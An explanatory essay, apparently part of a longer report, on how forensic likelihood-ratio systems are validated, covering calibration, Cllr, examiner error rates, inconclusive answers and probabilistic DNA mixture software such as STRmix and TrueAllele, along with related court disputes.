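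Feature-based ratios would be the obvious choice if they were easier to calculate accurately. Vergeer's glass data cover 18 elements, and describing how 18 measurements vary together takes 171 numbers, which a laboratory must estimate from perhaps a few hundred windows. The usual models also assume bell-shaped distributions that real glass doesn't follow. The resulting ratios are often badly wrong, so laboratories treat them as raw scores and convert them a second time. This corrects the ratios, but Vergeer points out that they can no longer be read as similarity divided by typicality. Morrison accepts this, provided the first stage took account of typicality.

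### Calibration and discrimination

Checking a tool means running it on pairs with known answers that its developers did not use to build it or to convert its scores into strengths of support. Discrimination is how well the tool separates same-source from different-source pairs. Calibration is whether the strengths it assigns agree with the test results.

Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps (2021), in *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, explain calibration using the example of a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days for which she gave a 90% chance of rain. Similarly, in a well-calibrated likelihood-ratio system, a stated value of 10 occurs ten times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. In their example of a badly calibrated system, 50 of 100 same-source pairs and 90 of 100 different-source pairs receive a ratio of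 10. The actual ratio for a stated 10 is therefore 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56, which slightly favours a different source.

A tool can be well calibrated without distinguishing same-source pairs from different-source pairs, and the reverse is also possible. If it gives every pair a likelihood ratio of 1, it is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never supports either conclusion. If it gives every same-source pair a ratio of 10 million and every different-source pair a ratio of 1 million, it separates the two groups perfectly but reports strong support for a common source even when the sources are different.

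Ordinary machine-learning accuracy measures only count right and wrong answers, so relying on them can lead to choosing the wrong tool. When McCarthy and his co-authors compared classifiers for phone data, a random forest was right slightly more often than the classifier they chose (86.6% against 85.0%), but its likelihood ratios were clearly worse.

### One number for both: Cllr

The usual summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It charges a penalty for every test pair and averages them. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula:

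**Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs ]**

A same-source pair with a very large ratio receives almost no penalty, as does a different-source pair with a ratio near zero. When a ratio supports the wrong conclusion, the penalty grows the further the ratio is from 1. A perfect tool scores 0. A tool that always reports a ratio of 1 receives a penalty of log₂ 2 for each pair and so scores 1, which means that any score above 1 is worse than having no tool.

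Here is the calculation for six invented pairs. The last two columns show the same pairs after PAV has used the known answers to recalculate their ratios.

| True source | Stated ratio | Penalty | Ratio after PAV | Penalty after PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 0.014 | infinite | 0 |
| Same | 10 | 0.138 | infinite | 0 |
| Same | 0.5 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | 2 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | 0.1 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
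| Different | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.58** | | **0.33** |

Cllr is 0.58. PAV gives the pairs the best ratios possible without changing their order (apart from ties), which lowers Cllr to 0.33. This remaining loss, called Cllr-min, comes from poor discrimination. The other 0.25, called Cllr-cal, comes from poor calibration. If the tool had given the fourth pair a ratio of 200 instead of 2, that pair's penalty would have been 7.65 and Cllr would have risen to 1.59, so one badly misleading ratio among six would have made the tool perform worse than one that always reports a ratio of 1.

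The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance*, a guide to its free software, uses simulated data to show the split between discrimination and calibration loss. A well-calibrated system had a Cllr of 0.51, nearly all of it discrimination loss. When the institute multiplied every likelihood ratio by 100, Cllr rose to 2.00, while Cllr-min, which measures discrimination loss, stayed at 0.49. The system still ranked the pairs equally well but overstated the support for "same source" by a factor of 100. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns against judging a system by only one of these losses.

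Developers can use Cllr to train a system as well as to test it. Vergeer trained his glass model this way, and its average Cllr was 0.034. The best earlier feature-based model, which other researchers had tested on comparable German glass, had 0.15. His institute's existing model, with a second conversion, still did better than both, at 0.022.

Cllr has limits that a court should know about. It gives equal weight to ratios that wrongly incriminate and ratios that wrongly exonerate, although the first error is worse in a legal system that puts avoiding wrongful convictions ahead of convicting the guilty. It also assumes even prior odds, but a related graph, the empirical cross-entropy plot, shows performance at other prior odds. Nobody can say what value of Cllr is good enough. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, 80 of which reported Cllr, and found no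 clear pattern in the values because they depended heavily on the test data. They want developers to test their systems on shared public datasets.

### Looking at the whole range

Graphs show where a tool goes wrong. A Tippett plot has the likelihood ratio along the bottom and two falling curves. One shows the share of same-source pairs that received at least that ratio, and the other shows the same for different-source pairs. A lawyer whose client faces a reported ratio of 200 can find 200 on the bottom axis and read off the share of different-source pairs in the test that scored at least as high.

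A PAV plot shows each ratio the tool stated against the ratio PAV would have given it. The points lie near the diagonal if the tool is well calibrated, and below it where the stated ratios favoured "same source" too much. Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps summarised the plot in a number called devPAV, which is the area between the PAV line and the diagonal, divided by the length of the range in which PAV gives finite ratios. Both axes are in powers of ten, so a devPAV of 1 means the stated ratios are wrong by a factor of about ten on average. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's simulation, devPAV rose from 0.12 to 1.95 when every ratio was multiplied by 100, which is two powers of ten.

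In their own simulations, devPAV separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as Cllr-cal in almost every condition, and they recommend using both. Morrison objects to using either measure in casework. PAV is fitted to the test pairs and then used to assess the tool on the same pairs, so it always produces some correction. He argues that once a laboratory has properly calibrated a tool, the remaining "error" is mostly chance differences between two samples of pairs.

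The Dutch simulation supports him. Its conversion curve had exactly the right shape for the data, yet Cllr-cal was 0.02 and devPAV was 0.12, rather than zero. But a devPAV of 1.95 is far too large to be due to chance, so the measures can still identify a tool that is badly wrong. They are least useful for choosing between two tools that are both nearly right.

### The 1-in-k bound

If a tool is calibrated, different-source pairs receive a likelihood ratio of k or more at most once in k times. Anyone can check this without special software.

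The proof takes three lines. Calibration means that a stated ratio V is V times as frequent among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs, so for each value:

P(ratio = V | different source) = P(ratio = V | same source) / V

Add this up over all values of V from k upwards. Each V is at least k, so dividing by V gives no more than dividing by k:

**P(ratio ≥ k | different source) ≤ P(ratio ≥ k | same source) / k ≤ 1/k**

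The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. Forensic statisticians call the resulting limit Turing's rule. If a Tippett plot shows that 3% of different-source pairs reached a ratio of 200, the tool overstates the evidence, because a calibrated tool would give a ratio that high to at most 0.5% of them, allowing for chance in a small test. The middle expression can give a stricter limit. If only a fifth of same-source pairs reach 200, the limit for different-source pairs falls to 0.1%.

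Passing the test doesn't prove that a tool is calibrated, since a tool that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 also passes. Buckleton and colleagues (2020), in *Are low LRs reliable?*, found that the rate at which DNA software supported people who had not contributed to a sample was well below the bound.

### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose a tool reports a ratio of a million, and its developers have tested it on 1,000 different-source pairs, none of which produced a ratio anywhere near that high. They should expect this result if the tool is calibrated, because a calibrated tool would produce such a ratio for at most one in a million different-source pairs. But a badly miscalibrated tool could easily produce the same result.

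If a tool reports a strength of support of one million for 1 in every 1,000 different-source pairs, the true strength of that result is at most 1,000. A test on 1,000 independent different-source pairs would have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing the problem.

If something has probability p on each trial, the chance of never seeing it in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if none of 1,000 different-source pairs receives a ratio of a million, the test still cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 1 in 333. Even if every same-source pair received a million, the result would support a ratio of only about 333. Supporting a ratio of a million this way would take around three million different-source pairs.

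Developers can create 499,500 different-source pairs from photographs of just 1,000 people. But those pairs aren't independent, because one person with a very ordinary face appears in 999 of them, and the set still contains only 1,000 faces. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) reports that even the organisers of a 2010 speaker-recognition evaluation underestimated how many trials they needed, and that both calibration and testing required very large sets.

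A ratio of a million may be correct, but it must rest on assumptions in the tool's model, such as the assumption that different parts of a DNA profile vary independently. The developers have to justify those assumptions separately.

Reference databases set similar limits. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) considers a Y-chromosome DNA profile, which men inherit from their fathers, that matches the suspect but appears nowhere in a database of n men. The simplest method adds the crime-scene profile to the database and estimates its frequency as 1 in n + 1, which makes the likelihood ratio n + 1. The ratio reported to a court then depends only on the size of the database. For any such profile, it is 1,001 with 1,000 men in the database and 20,001 with 20,000. A more cautious version gives a ratio about half as large. More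 elaborate methods use more of the genetic information.

### The ratio behind an "identification"

The same discipline applies to categorical conclusions, whether a person or a program makes them. If an examiner makes no false identifications in 1,000 different-source trials, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, by the rule of three. A test with no errors therefore never justifies a claim of "zero error".

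If examiners report an identification for 70% of same-source pairs and 0.5% of different-source pairs, an identification has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.005, or 140. On the verbal scale this is "moderately strong support", which is less than most people would expect from an identification. For an examiner with the same 70% hit rate and no false identifications in 1,000 trials, the test supports a ratio of only about 230, although the observed rates alone would give an infinite one.

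In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 US examiners made 1,811 comparisons of fired cartridge cases. They reported an identification for 851 of 911 same-source pairs and, wrongly, for 5 of 900 different-source pairs. Allowing for differences between examiners, the researchers estimated that an identification was about 177 times as likely for a same-source pair as for a different-source pair, with a 95% interval from 71 to over 1,000. The interval is wide because the false identification rate was estimated from only five errors.

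These ratios depend on where the examiner sets the threshold for an identification. Suppose the examiner in the first example becomes more willing to identify, and now identifies 80% of same-source pairs but also 2% of different-source pairs. The report uses the same word, but the ratio falls from 140 to 40. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners who adjust their threshold to the other evidence in a case should at least disclose it, though it notes that little is known about how they set thresholds in casework. A laboratory can also shift a program's threshold by changing a setting.

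A deeper objection is that the method assigns a likelihood ratio to the examiner's report of an identification, when the evidence is really the marks on the cartridge case. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* calls this "putting the cart before the horse", because the existing data determine which likelihood ratio is used. That criticism is fair where software can measure the marks. Where it can't, the ratio for the examiner's conclusion is often the best figure available, and a court is better off with it than with the word "identification" alone.

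### Inconclusive answers

Most examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and this changes both the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose that examiners judge 1,000 pairs of each kind:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source pairs | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Different-source pairs | 5 | 500 | 495 |

If the calculation includes every pair, the hit rate is 70% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, so an identification has a likelihood ratio of 140. Excluding inconclusive answers, as PCAST suggested, raises the hit rate to 93% (700 of 750) and doubles the false-positive rate to 1% (5 of 500), which lowers the ratio to 93.

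The correct figure for a reported identification is 140. Examiners reached a firm answer for 75% of same-source pairs but only 50% of different-source pairs, so the fact that an examiner reached one is evidence for "same source", with a ratio of 1.5. Leaving out the inconclusive answers ignores this evidence and gives 93.3, which must be multiplied by 1.5 to get 140. In other tests, examiners could reach firm answers more often for different-source pairs, and leaving out the inconclusive answers would then overstate the strength of an identification.

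An "inconclusive" answer has a ratio of 0.5 in this table, so it favours the defence. In the cartridge-case study, examiners gave that answer for 6.5% of same-source pairs and 35.9% of different-source pairs, a ratio of 0.18. For one of the two gun models the ratio was 0.018, so an inconclusive answer raised the odds of a different source about 56-fold. Guyll and his co-authors conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

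Error rates alone can hide all this. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a method that answers "inconclusive" every time. It never makes an error and never tells anyone anything. They also compare two less extreme methods:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
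| Method A, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods have false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%. But an inconclusive answer has a ratio of 0.25 from method A and 4 from method B, so it supports opposite propositions depending on the method. Swofford and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish the whole table, so that readers can calculate any rate or ratio without deciding whether "inconclusive" counts as a mistake.

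Some researchers want to count an inconclusive answer as an error when a panel of experts believes the marks allowed a firm answer, because an examiner can otherwise keep a low error rate by refusing every hard comparison. *How to make better forensic decisions* similarly argues that the inconclusive option removes the difficult cases from the test data. But the panel can be wrong, and Guyll and colleagues warn that such a scheme could mark a true identification as an error. Swofford and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to ask separately whether the examiner followed the laboratory's procedure, since an inconclusive answer can violate that procedure even though it is neither true nor false about the source.

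Pooled figures are also less informative about an individual examiner when examiners behave differently. In the cartridge-case study, some examiners often answered "inconclusive" for different-source pairs while others rarely or never did, so the average ratio of 0.18 may not describe either group.

### Why the test must match the case

All of these figures describe the pairs in the test. The face program's ratio of 200 came from photographs that may differ from those in the case, both in quality and in the kinds of people they show. If the shop's camera recorded a dim image from high on a wall, perhaps only 4% of same-source pairs would score around 0.98, instead of 40%. With the same 0.2% of different-source pairs, the ratio would drop from 200 to 20. The ratio could also drop if the still plainly shows a young man but the test compared people of all ages and both sexes. Young men resemble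 each other more than people in general do, so perhaps 1% of different-source pairs among them would score around 0.98. With the original 40% of same-source pairs, the ratio would be 40.

Morrison gives examples from real voice cases. In one, the questioned recording was a mobile-phone call with the speaker far from the phone, and the known recording was a landline call from a room with a strong echo. The system's developers had trained it on high-quality audio and had not calibrated it. In another, the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and the questioned recordings came from a hidden microphone in a noisy car. The calibration data were clean recordings of people with standard southern English accents, with only one recording per person. The "same-speaker" pairs were therefore two pieces of the same recording, which sound more alike than two conversations on different days.

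When the two items in a case differ in quality, the test pairs should differ in the same way, with one good photograph and one poor still in each pair. The software should also not have been trained on anyone in the test. McCarthy and his co-authors kept each volunteer entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that training on a person couldn't improve the system's results on that same person.

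Some mismatches matter more than others, and developers can measure their effects. In the phone study, testing on an iPhone model missing from the training data raised Cllr by 0.04 on average and by 0.19 in the worst case. Testing on a new carrying position, such as a backpack instead of a pocket, made no significant difference.

Measures of calibration cannot reveal that a laboratory chose the wrong kind of data. Laboratories often collect one set of pairs and use half to calibrate the tool and half to test it. If all the pairs are clean studio recordings, the tool will get an excellent Cllr in the test but fail on a muffled call. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) points out that suitable test data are as hard to find as suitable calibration data, and a laboratory that lacks one will usually lack the other.

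Someone therefore has to judge whether the data are close enough to the case, and Morrison accepts that this judgement is subjective. He asks the examiner to describe the conversion model and the data in the report, so that another expert can review the choice and the parties can argue about it in court. The defence's expert will seldom have the software or the data, and may have only that description to work from.

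## How far can the numbers from DNA mixture software be trusted?

A clean DNA profile from one person is easy to read. The laboratory looks at about 20 places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats, and counts the repeats. Each person has two versions of each locus, called alleles, one from each parent. The laboratory's instrument draws each allele as a peak, which is taller when there is more DNA.

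If several people have handled the same object, the peaks from their DNA appear on one chart, with nothing to show which peaks belong to whom. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to several fingerprints left on top of one another (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024). Laboratories now often face this problem because they can get a profile from a few skin cells.

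The chart is also an imperfect record. When there is very little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment from elsewhere may appear (drop-in). The copying process that makes DNA measurable also produces stutter, a small false peak typically positioned one repeat below the real allele. It can look just like an allele from someone who left very little DNA. Contributors may share alleles, so a mixture from three people can look like it came from two, and the analyst has to estimate how many there were.

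Statisticians devised workarounds for all this, but according to *First impressions matter*, a study of probabilistic reporting, these could be biased if the analyst settled on one reading of the chart before calculating how rare it was. Probabilistic genotyping software assigns a weight to each of many possible readings.

### How the software weighs the possibilities

In an invented example, one locus in a two-person mixture has tall peaks at 11 and 13 repeats and a short one at 16. This example assumes that the tall pair belongs to the person who left most of the DNA, and that the 16 is a real allele from the second person. The second person's other allele could be another 16, could be hidden under one of the tall peaks, or could have dropped out. For each possibility, the program calculates how probable the peaks would be and multiplies that by how common the pair of alleles is.

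| Second person's alleles | Relative probability of the peaks | Share of population | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 16 | 0.4 | 1% | 0.0040 |
| 13 and 16 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.0080 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.0005 |
| 16 and one that dropped out | 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.0065 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0190** |

The total is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, where the second person is unknown. If the suspect's alleles are 11 and 16, the numerator is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4 / 0.019, or about 21. A clean profile with the same two alleles would have given 100. With g standing for each pair of alleles the second person could have, the formula is:

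**likelihood ratio = P(peaks | suspect's alleles) / Σ [P(peaks | g) × P(g)]**

If the suspect instead has 16 and 18, the ratio is still about 5 against the suspect, even though there is no peak at 18, because the 18 could have dropped out. If the program had treated drop-out as ten times less probable, the ratio would have been 0.76, which slightly favours someone else as the source.

The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so the total can be enormous. Twenty loci with a ratio of 21 each give a total of about 10²⁶. Differences between programs multiply too, so if one program's ratio is twice the other's at each of 20 loci, their totals differ by a factor of about a million.

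Discrete programs use only which alleles are present, while continuous programs, such as STRmix, TrueAllele and the open-source EuroForMix, also use peak heights. In *A crime case involving a mixture of three individuals*, EuroForMix gave a likelihood ratio of about 5 million, roughly 27 times the ratio from relMix, which doesn't use peak heights. All of these programs are statistical models, not neural networks, although Sallavaci notes that developers have built machine-learning tools to estimate the number of contributors.

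The analyst still makes important choices before the program runs, including which peaks to dismiss as artefacts and how many contributors to assume (*The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*). According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), STRmix's developers announced in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using the program and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

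### Tests on mixtures with known contributors

PROVEDIt is a public collection of profiles that researchers made from known people's DNA in known amounts. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, used STRmix and EuroForMix to analyse 428 of its mixtures, each containing DNA from two to four people. They made 1,257 comparisons with true contributors and 1,257 with non-contributors.

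With plenty of DNA and few contributors, the ratios for the two groups were far apart. With less DNA or more contributors, both sets of ratios moved towards 1, as they should when a sample contains less information. But STRmix also excluded two true contributors to two-person mixtures, giving each a ratio of zero.

The test was easier than casework in one respect, because the researchers gave both programs the true number of contributors. It was also too small to check very large ratios. By the rule of three, even 1,257 independent comparisons with non-contributors and no false results could only rule out a false-result rate above about 1 in 420. The test mainly measured discrimination. According to Butler and colleagues, DNA analysts use calibration tests less widely, though some groups have begun to use them. In 2024, one such group ran the same 428 mixtures through EuroForMix and a related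 program. Ratios above 1,000 for true contributors were similar to those from other software, and misleading support for non-contributors was mostly a problem at low ratios.

Laboratories and developers have done much larger studies of their own. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, describes validation of STRmix by 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures, in which the software performed consistently across different kits and instruments. In Perlin, Dormer and colleagues' *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (2014), TrueAllele's developer and the Virginia state laboratory compared interpretation methods on real evidence, making 111 comparisons from 72 criminal cases. The true answers in real cases aren't known, so such a study can show that one method extracts more information than another, but it can't measure how often either is wrong.

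Researchers can also run the same mixtures through two programs, or through one program in several laboratories. NIST's review collected 20 comparisons of this kind, including these three:

| Comparison | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix in three laboratories (2024) | 265 profiles, with identical input files | Over 92% of ratios within a factor of 10 |
| STRmix and EuroForMix (2021) | 129 mixtures; figure excludes contributors with rare alleles | 84% of true contributors' ratios within a factor of 100 |
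| STRmix and TrueAllele (2024) | 152 comparisons from 48 mixtures | 52% within a factor of 100; 26% apart by a factor of 10,000 or more |

Some very large differences between programs' likelihood ratios have no practical effect. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) tested another continuous program, MaSTR, in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR gave a ratio of about 6 × 10²⁸ and EuroForMix gave about 7 × 10¹⁶. Either number leads to the same conclusion with any sensible prior odds. A difference of a few powers of ten matters much more when one of the ratios is below 100.

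The researchers who compared STRmix with TrueAllele applied similar reasoning, and judged that only 14 of their 152 comparisons differed in a way that would affect the conclusion. But they treated ratios between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as uninformative. That rule is generous, because under Bayes' rule a ratio of 1/900 leads to very different odds than a ratio of 900. The programs' worst disagreement was over a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor. TrueAllele's ratio was more than 10 million to 1 against the person having contributed, and STRmix's was more than a million to 1 in favour.

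NIST concluded that it couldn't judge how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. Its reviewers examined 72 published studies of the software and 20 summaries of laboratories' own validations, and found that most omitted details an outsider would need to assess reliability, such as the individual likelihood ratios or how many alleles the contributors shared. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately. The reviewers declined because other people still couldn't check the data and would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

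They also argued that a likelihood ratio cannot be checked against a correct value, because it depends on the model and the assumptions. But they called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, provided that the laboratory has tested it on samples as complex as the one in the case. The published tests are good evidence that the leading programs can separate contributors from non-contributors in reasonably strong samples, but much weaker evidence that a particular ratio from a poor sample, say 40,000, is about right.

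### Little DNA, many people, and relatives

A 2024 study of eight laboratories, quoted by Butler and colleagues, found that results were essentially the same when a contributor had left at least about 100 to 150 picograms of DNA, roughly the amount in 15 to 25 cells. Below that, alleles start to drop out, and the likelihood ratio depends more on how the program models the missing alleles.

The numbers become less reliable as the number of contributors rises, partly because analysts disagree about how many there are. In a recent proficiency test with a four-person mixture, participants assumed three to five contributors. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 10² to 10²⁸, and seven answers wrongly favoured exclusion. Participants used several programs and different propositions, so the software didn't cause all of the spread. Most proficiency tests instead use simple two-person mixtures with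 plenty of DNA, on which analysts do very well.

Relatives of the suspect pose a different problem. The usual alternative proposition is that an unrelated person contributed the DNA. But a full brother has at least a one-in-four chance of having the same two alleles as the suspect at any locus. Even for a clean profile, the likelihood ratio at that locus therefore can't exceed 4 if the alternative is a brother, although it might be 100 if the alternative is a stranger. Over 20 such loci, the combined ratio would be at most about a trillion for a brother, compared with 10⁴⁰ for a stranger. A trillion is still very strong evidence, but a poor mixture gives a much lower ratio even for a stranger, and the ratio for a brother may be too low to provide much support.

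If both relatives are in the mixture, their shared alleles also make it harder to count the contributors and tell them apart. *Searching for related contributors to a DNA mixture using single cell analysis* (2026) examines a way to avoid this problem, in which the laboratory isolates and profiles individual cells and software groups the profiles by person. In tens of thousands of simulations, the grouping the software rated most probable was the true one.

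None of these ratios reflects how the DNA got there, so a swab from a light switch can produce much the same ratio as a large bloodstain.

### One drug package, two ratios

The best-known disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele comes from a federal drug case in California. At the defendant's request, laboratories tested two drug packages for DNA and found a two-person mixture on each. For one package, both programs' results supported the proposition that the defendant had not contributed to the mixture. STRmix's ratio for that proposition was 24, while TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

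These numbers could lead to opposite conclusions. If the other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the package, STRmix's result would lower them to about 4 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make them 12,000 to 1 that it wasn't.

William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, examined the results locus by locus. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson (2023) traced the gap to differences in the programs' modelling, the peak heights they accepted, and their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also criticised TrueAllele for assigning ratios at some loci by what he called an ad hoc procedure. In his view, the case showed that such analyses rest on many contestable assumptions, and that developers must test the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

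Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele and runs Cybergenetics, the company that sells it, had a simpler explanation. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, wrote that the two programs had received different data. STRmix ignores peaks below a height that the laboratory sets, in this case 40 units. TrueAllele has no such threshold and models the background noise instead. Perlin and his co-authors reran STRmix at several thresholds:

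| Minimum peak height | Peaks used | Ratio against contribution |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 units (as in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, no threshold | 210 | 1.2 million and above |

They concluded that more data yields more information, and the table partly supports this. Similarly, in the 2024 comparison of the two programs, STRmix's ratios for contributors who had left little DNA moved closer to TrueAllele's when the researchers lowered STRmix's threshold to 10.

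But the table also shows that the result was fragile. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 added just 14 peaks and multiplied the ratio by more than a million. Lowering it again added 16 more peaks but reduced the ratio. Most of TrueAllele's 210 peaks can't have been alleles, because two people normally have at most four different alleles at a locus, or 84 across the 21 loci. Those that weren't alleles were stutter or noise, so TrueAllele's result depended heavily on how well it models them. Nobody knows whose DNA was on the package, so we can't tell from this case which program was closer to the truth.

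Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), who included John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, replied for the STRmix side in another *Commentary On* the article. A common defence of a fixed threshold is that the laboratory should set it at the height below which real peaks cannot be told from noise. An analyst who tries several thresholds in a live case will have several ratios and no principled way to choose between them. That is a good reason not to pick a threshold after seeing the results, but it does little to justify withholding the other ratios from the court when a small change in the threshold would have multiplied the ratio by a million.

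Cybergenetics claims in *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) that changing the threshold had the same effect in the New York murder case *People v. Hillary*. The company competes with STRmix and concludes that laboratories should use software without thresholds.

The California case ended without a verdict on the science. According to Perlin and his co-authors, the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in 2023.

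The argument later turned bitter, partly because of an older dispute about what counts as proof that the software works. In 2017 PCAST reported that Perlin had said at a meeting that it was "mathematically impossible" for his approach to implicate someone wrongly. PCAST rejected that claim and called for tests on samples like those in casework. Perlin denies having said it. Thompson's (2023) *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* reproduces an email in which Buckleton, who was at the meeting, supported PCAST's account. Whether or not Perlin made the claim, it is wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated program will sometimes give a non-contributor a likelihood ratio above 1.

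### Should a ratio have an interval?

A court that hears "24" from one program and "1.2 million" from another might reasonably ask for a margin of error. In 2017 Steve Lund and Hari Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, questioned whether experts should be handing over a single ratio at all. (Iyer is also a co-author of NIST's later review and of the PROVEDIt study.)

Lund and Iyer argue that Bayes' rule guides people in updating their own beliefs and doesn't justify asking a juror to adopt an expert's ratio, which depends on that expert's choice of model and data. NIST illustrated the argument with two experts who both reason correctly but arrive at ratios of 50 and 500, leaving the juror no way to tell which to use. Lund and Iyer don't want courts to ban likelihood ratios, which they accept where any two assessors' ratios would differ too little to matter. They offer a framework for finding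 out when that is so.

Many statisticians reply that a likelihood ratio already includes the expert's uncertainty, so it can't have an interval of its own. Suppose an analyst thinks a profile's frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The probability that a random person has the profile is the average of the two, 0.0055, and the ratio is 1 / 0.0055, or about 182. The analyst's doubt has already pulled the ratio towards 100, the lower of the two possible values. A juror who also heard that the ratio was "somewhere between 100 and 1,000" might discount the evidence twice for the same doubt.

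The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the uncertainties the expert has averaged over. An analyst who runs STRmix doesn't average over the possibility that TrueAllele has the better model. An ordinary statistical interval wouldn't cover that possibility either, because it usually reflects the limited size of a database or the randomness of a calculation. Nobody could have told from TrueAllele's range of 1.2 million to 16.7 million across populations that another program would produce 24. To learn how much the choice of model matters, the court needs to see results under different reasonable assumptions, together with tests on similar samples.

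Some laboratories compromise by reporting a lower bound. The program recalculates the ratio many times with slightly different allele frequencies, and the laboratory reports a value near the bottom of the resulting range. STRmix can produce such a bound, called a highest posterior density ratio. If the ratio is 5,000 and the bound is 2,000, the laboratory reports 2,000, which favors the defendant to allow for uncertainty in the allele frequency database.

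The policy is harder to apply when the findings favour the defendant. Suppose the likelihood ratio for the defendant having contributed DNA is 1/24, with a range from 1/50 to 1/10. Reporting the lower bound, 1/50, helps the defendant but overstates the evidence, while reporting the upper bound, 1/10, is more modest but withholds some of the support the defendant is entitled to. A laboratory has to decide whether to be cautious about the evidence or lenient to the accused, and it should state which it chose.

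The forensic scientist Christophe Champod, responding to Lund and Iyer, thought that statistical purity mattered less than telling jurors where the data came from and why the expert judged it as they did. That is sound advice, but jurors also need some idea of how much the number could vary.

### Rulings on mixture software

A US laboratory must do its own testing of one of these programs before using it in casework. The results can establish an operating range, such as mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. As Jin and colleagues recount, the federal courts in *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston* excluded results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's range. In *United States v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds. The court in *United States v. Anderson* treated the software's compliance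 with published standards as a reason for admission.

Compliance with ASB 018, a US standard for this software, may be less reassuring than it sounds. Jin and her co-authors examined validation reports from five laboratories. All five reports could be read as compliant, yet no laboratory had used the failures it observed to set limits on when analysts may use the program. The standard often requires a laboratory only to "address" or "consider" a factor, which it can do with little or no testing. If a laboratory has set no limits, a defendant can hardly argue, as in *Ortiz*, that a sample falls outside the laboratory's range.

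Cybergenetics says its software has survived more than 50 admissibility challenges in court, according to its June 2026 press release, *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges*. Even if the vendor's count is accurate, a judge's decision to let a jury hear a result doesn't establish that the likelihood ratio is right for that sample.

### Access to the source code

STRmix and TrueAllele are commercial products, and defendants have repeatedly asked to inspect their code. Courts have disagreed about whether to allow this. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before trial. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the code. *DNA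 Mixture Deconvolution* lists proprietary code among the main concerns about STRmix, and notes that the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, has stressed the importance of outside review.

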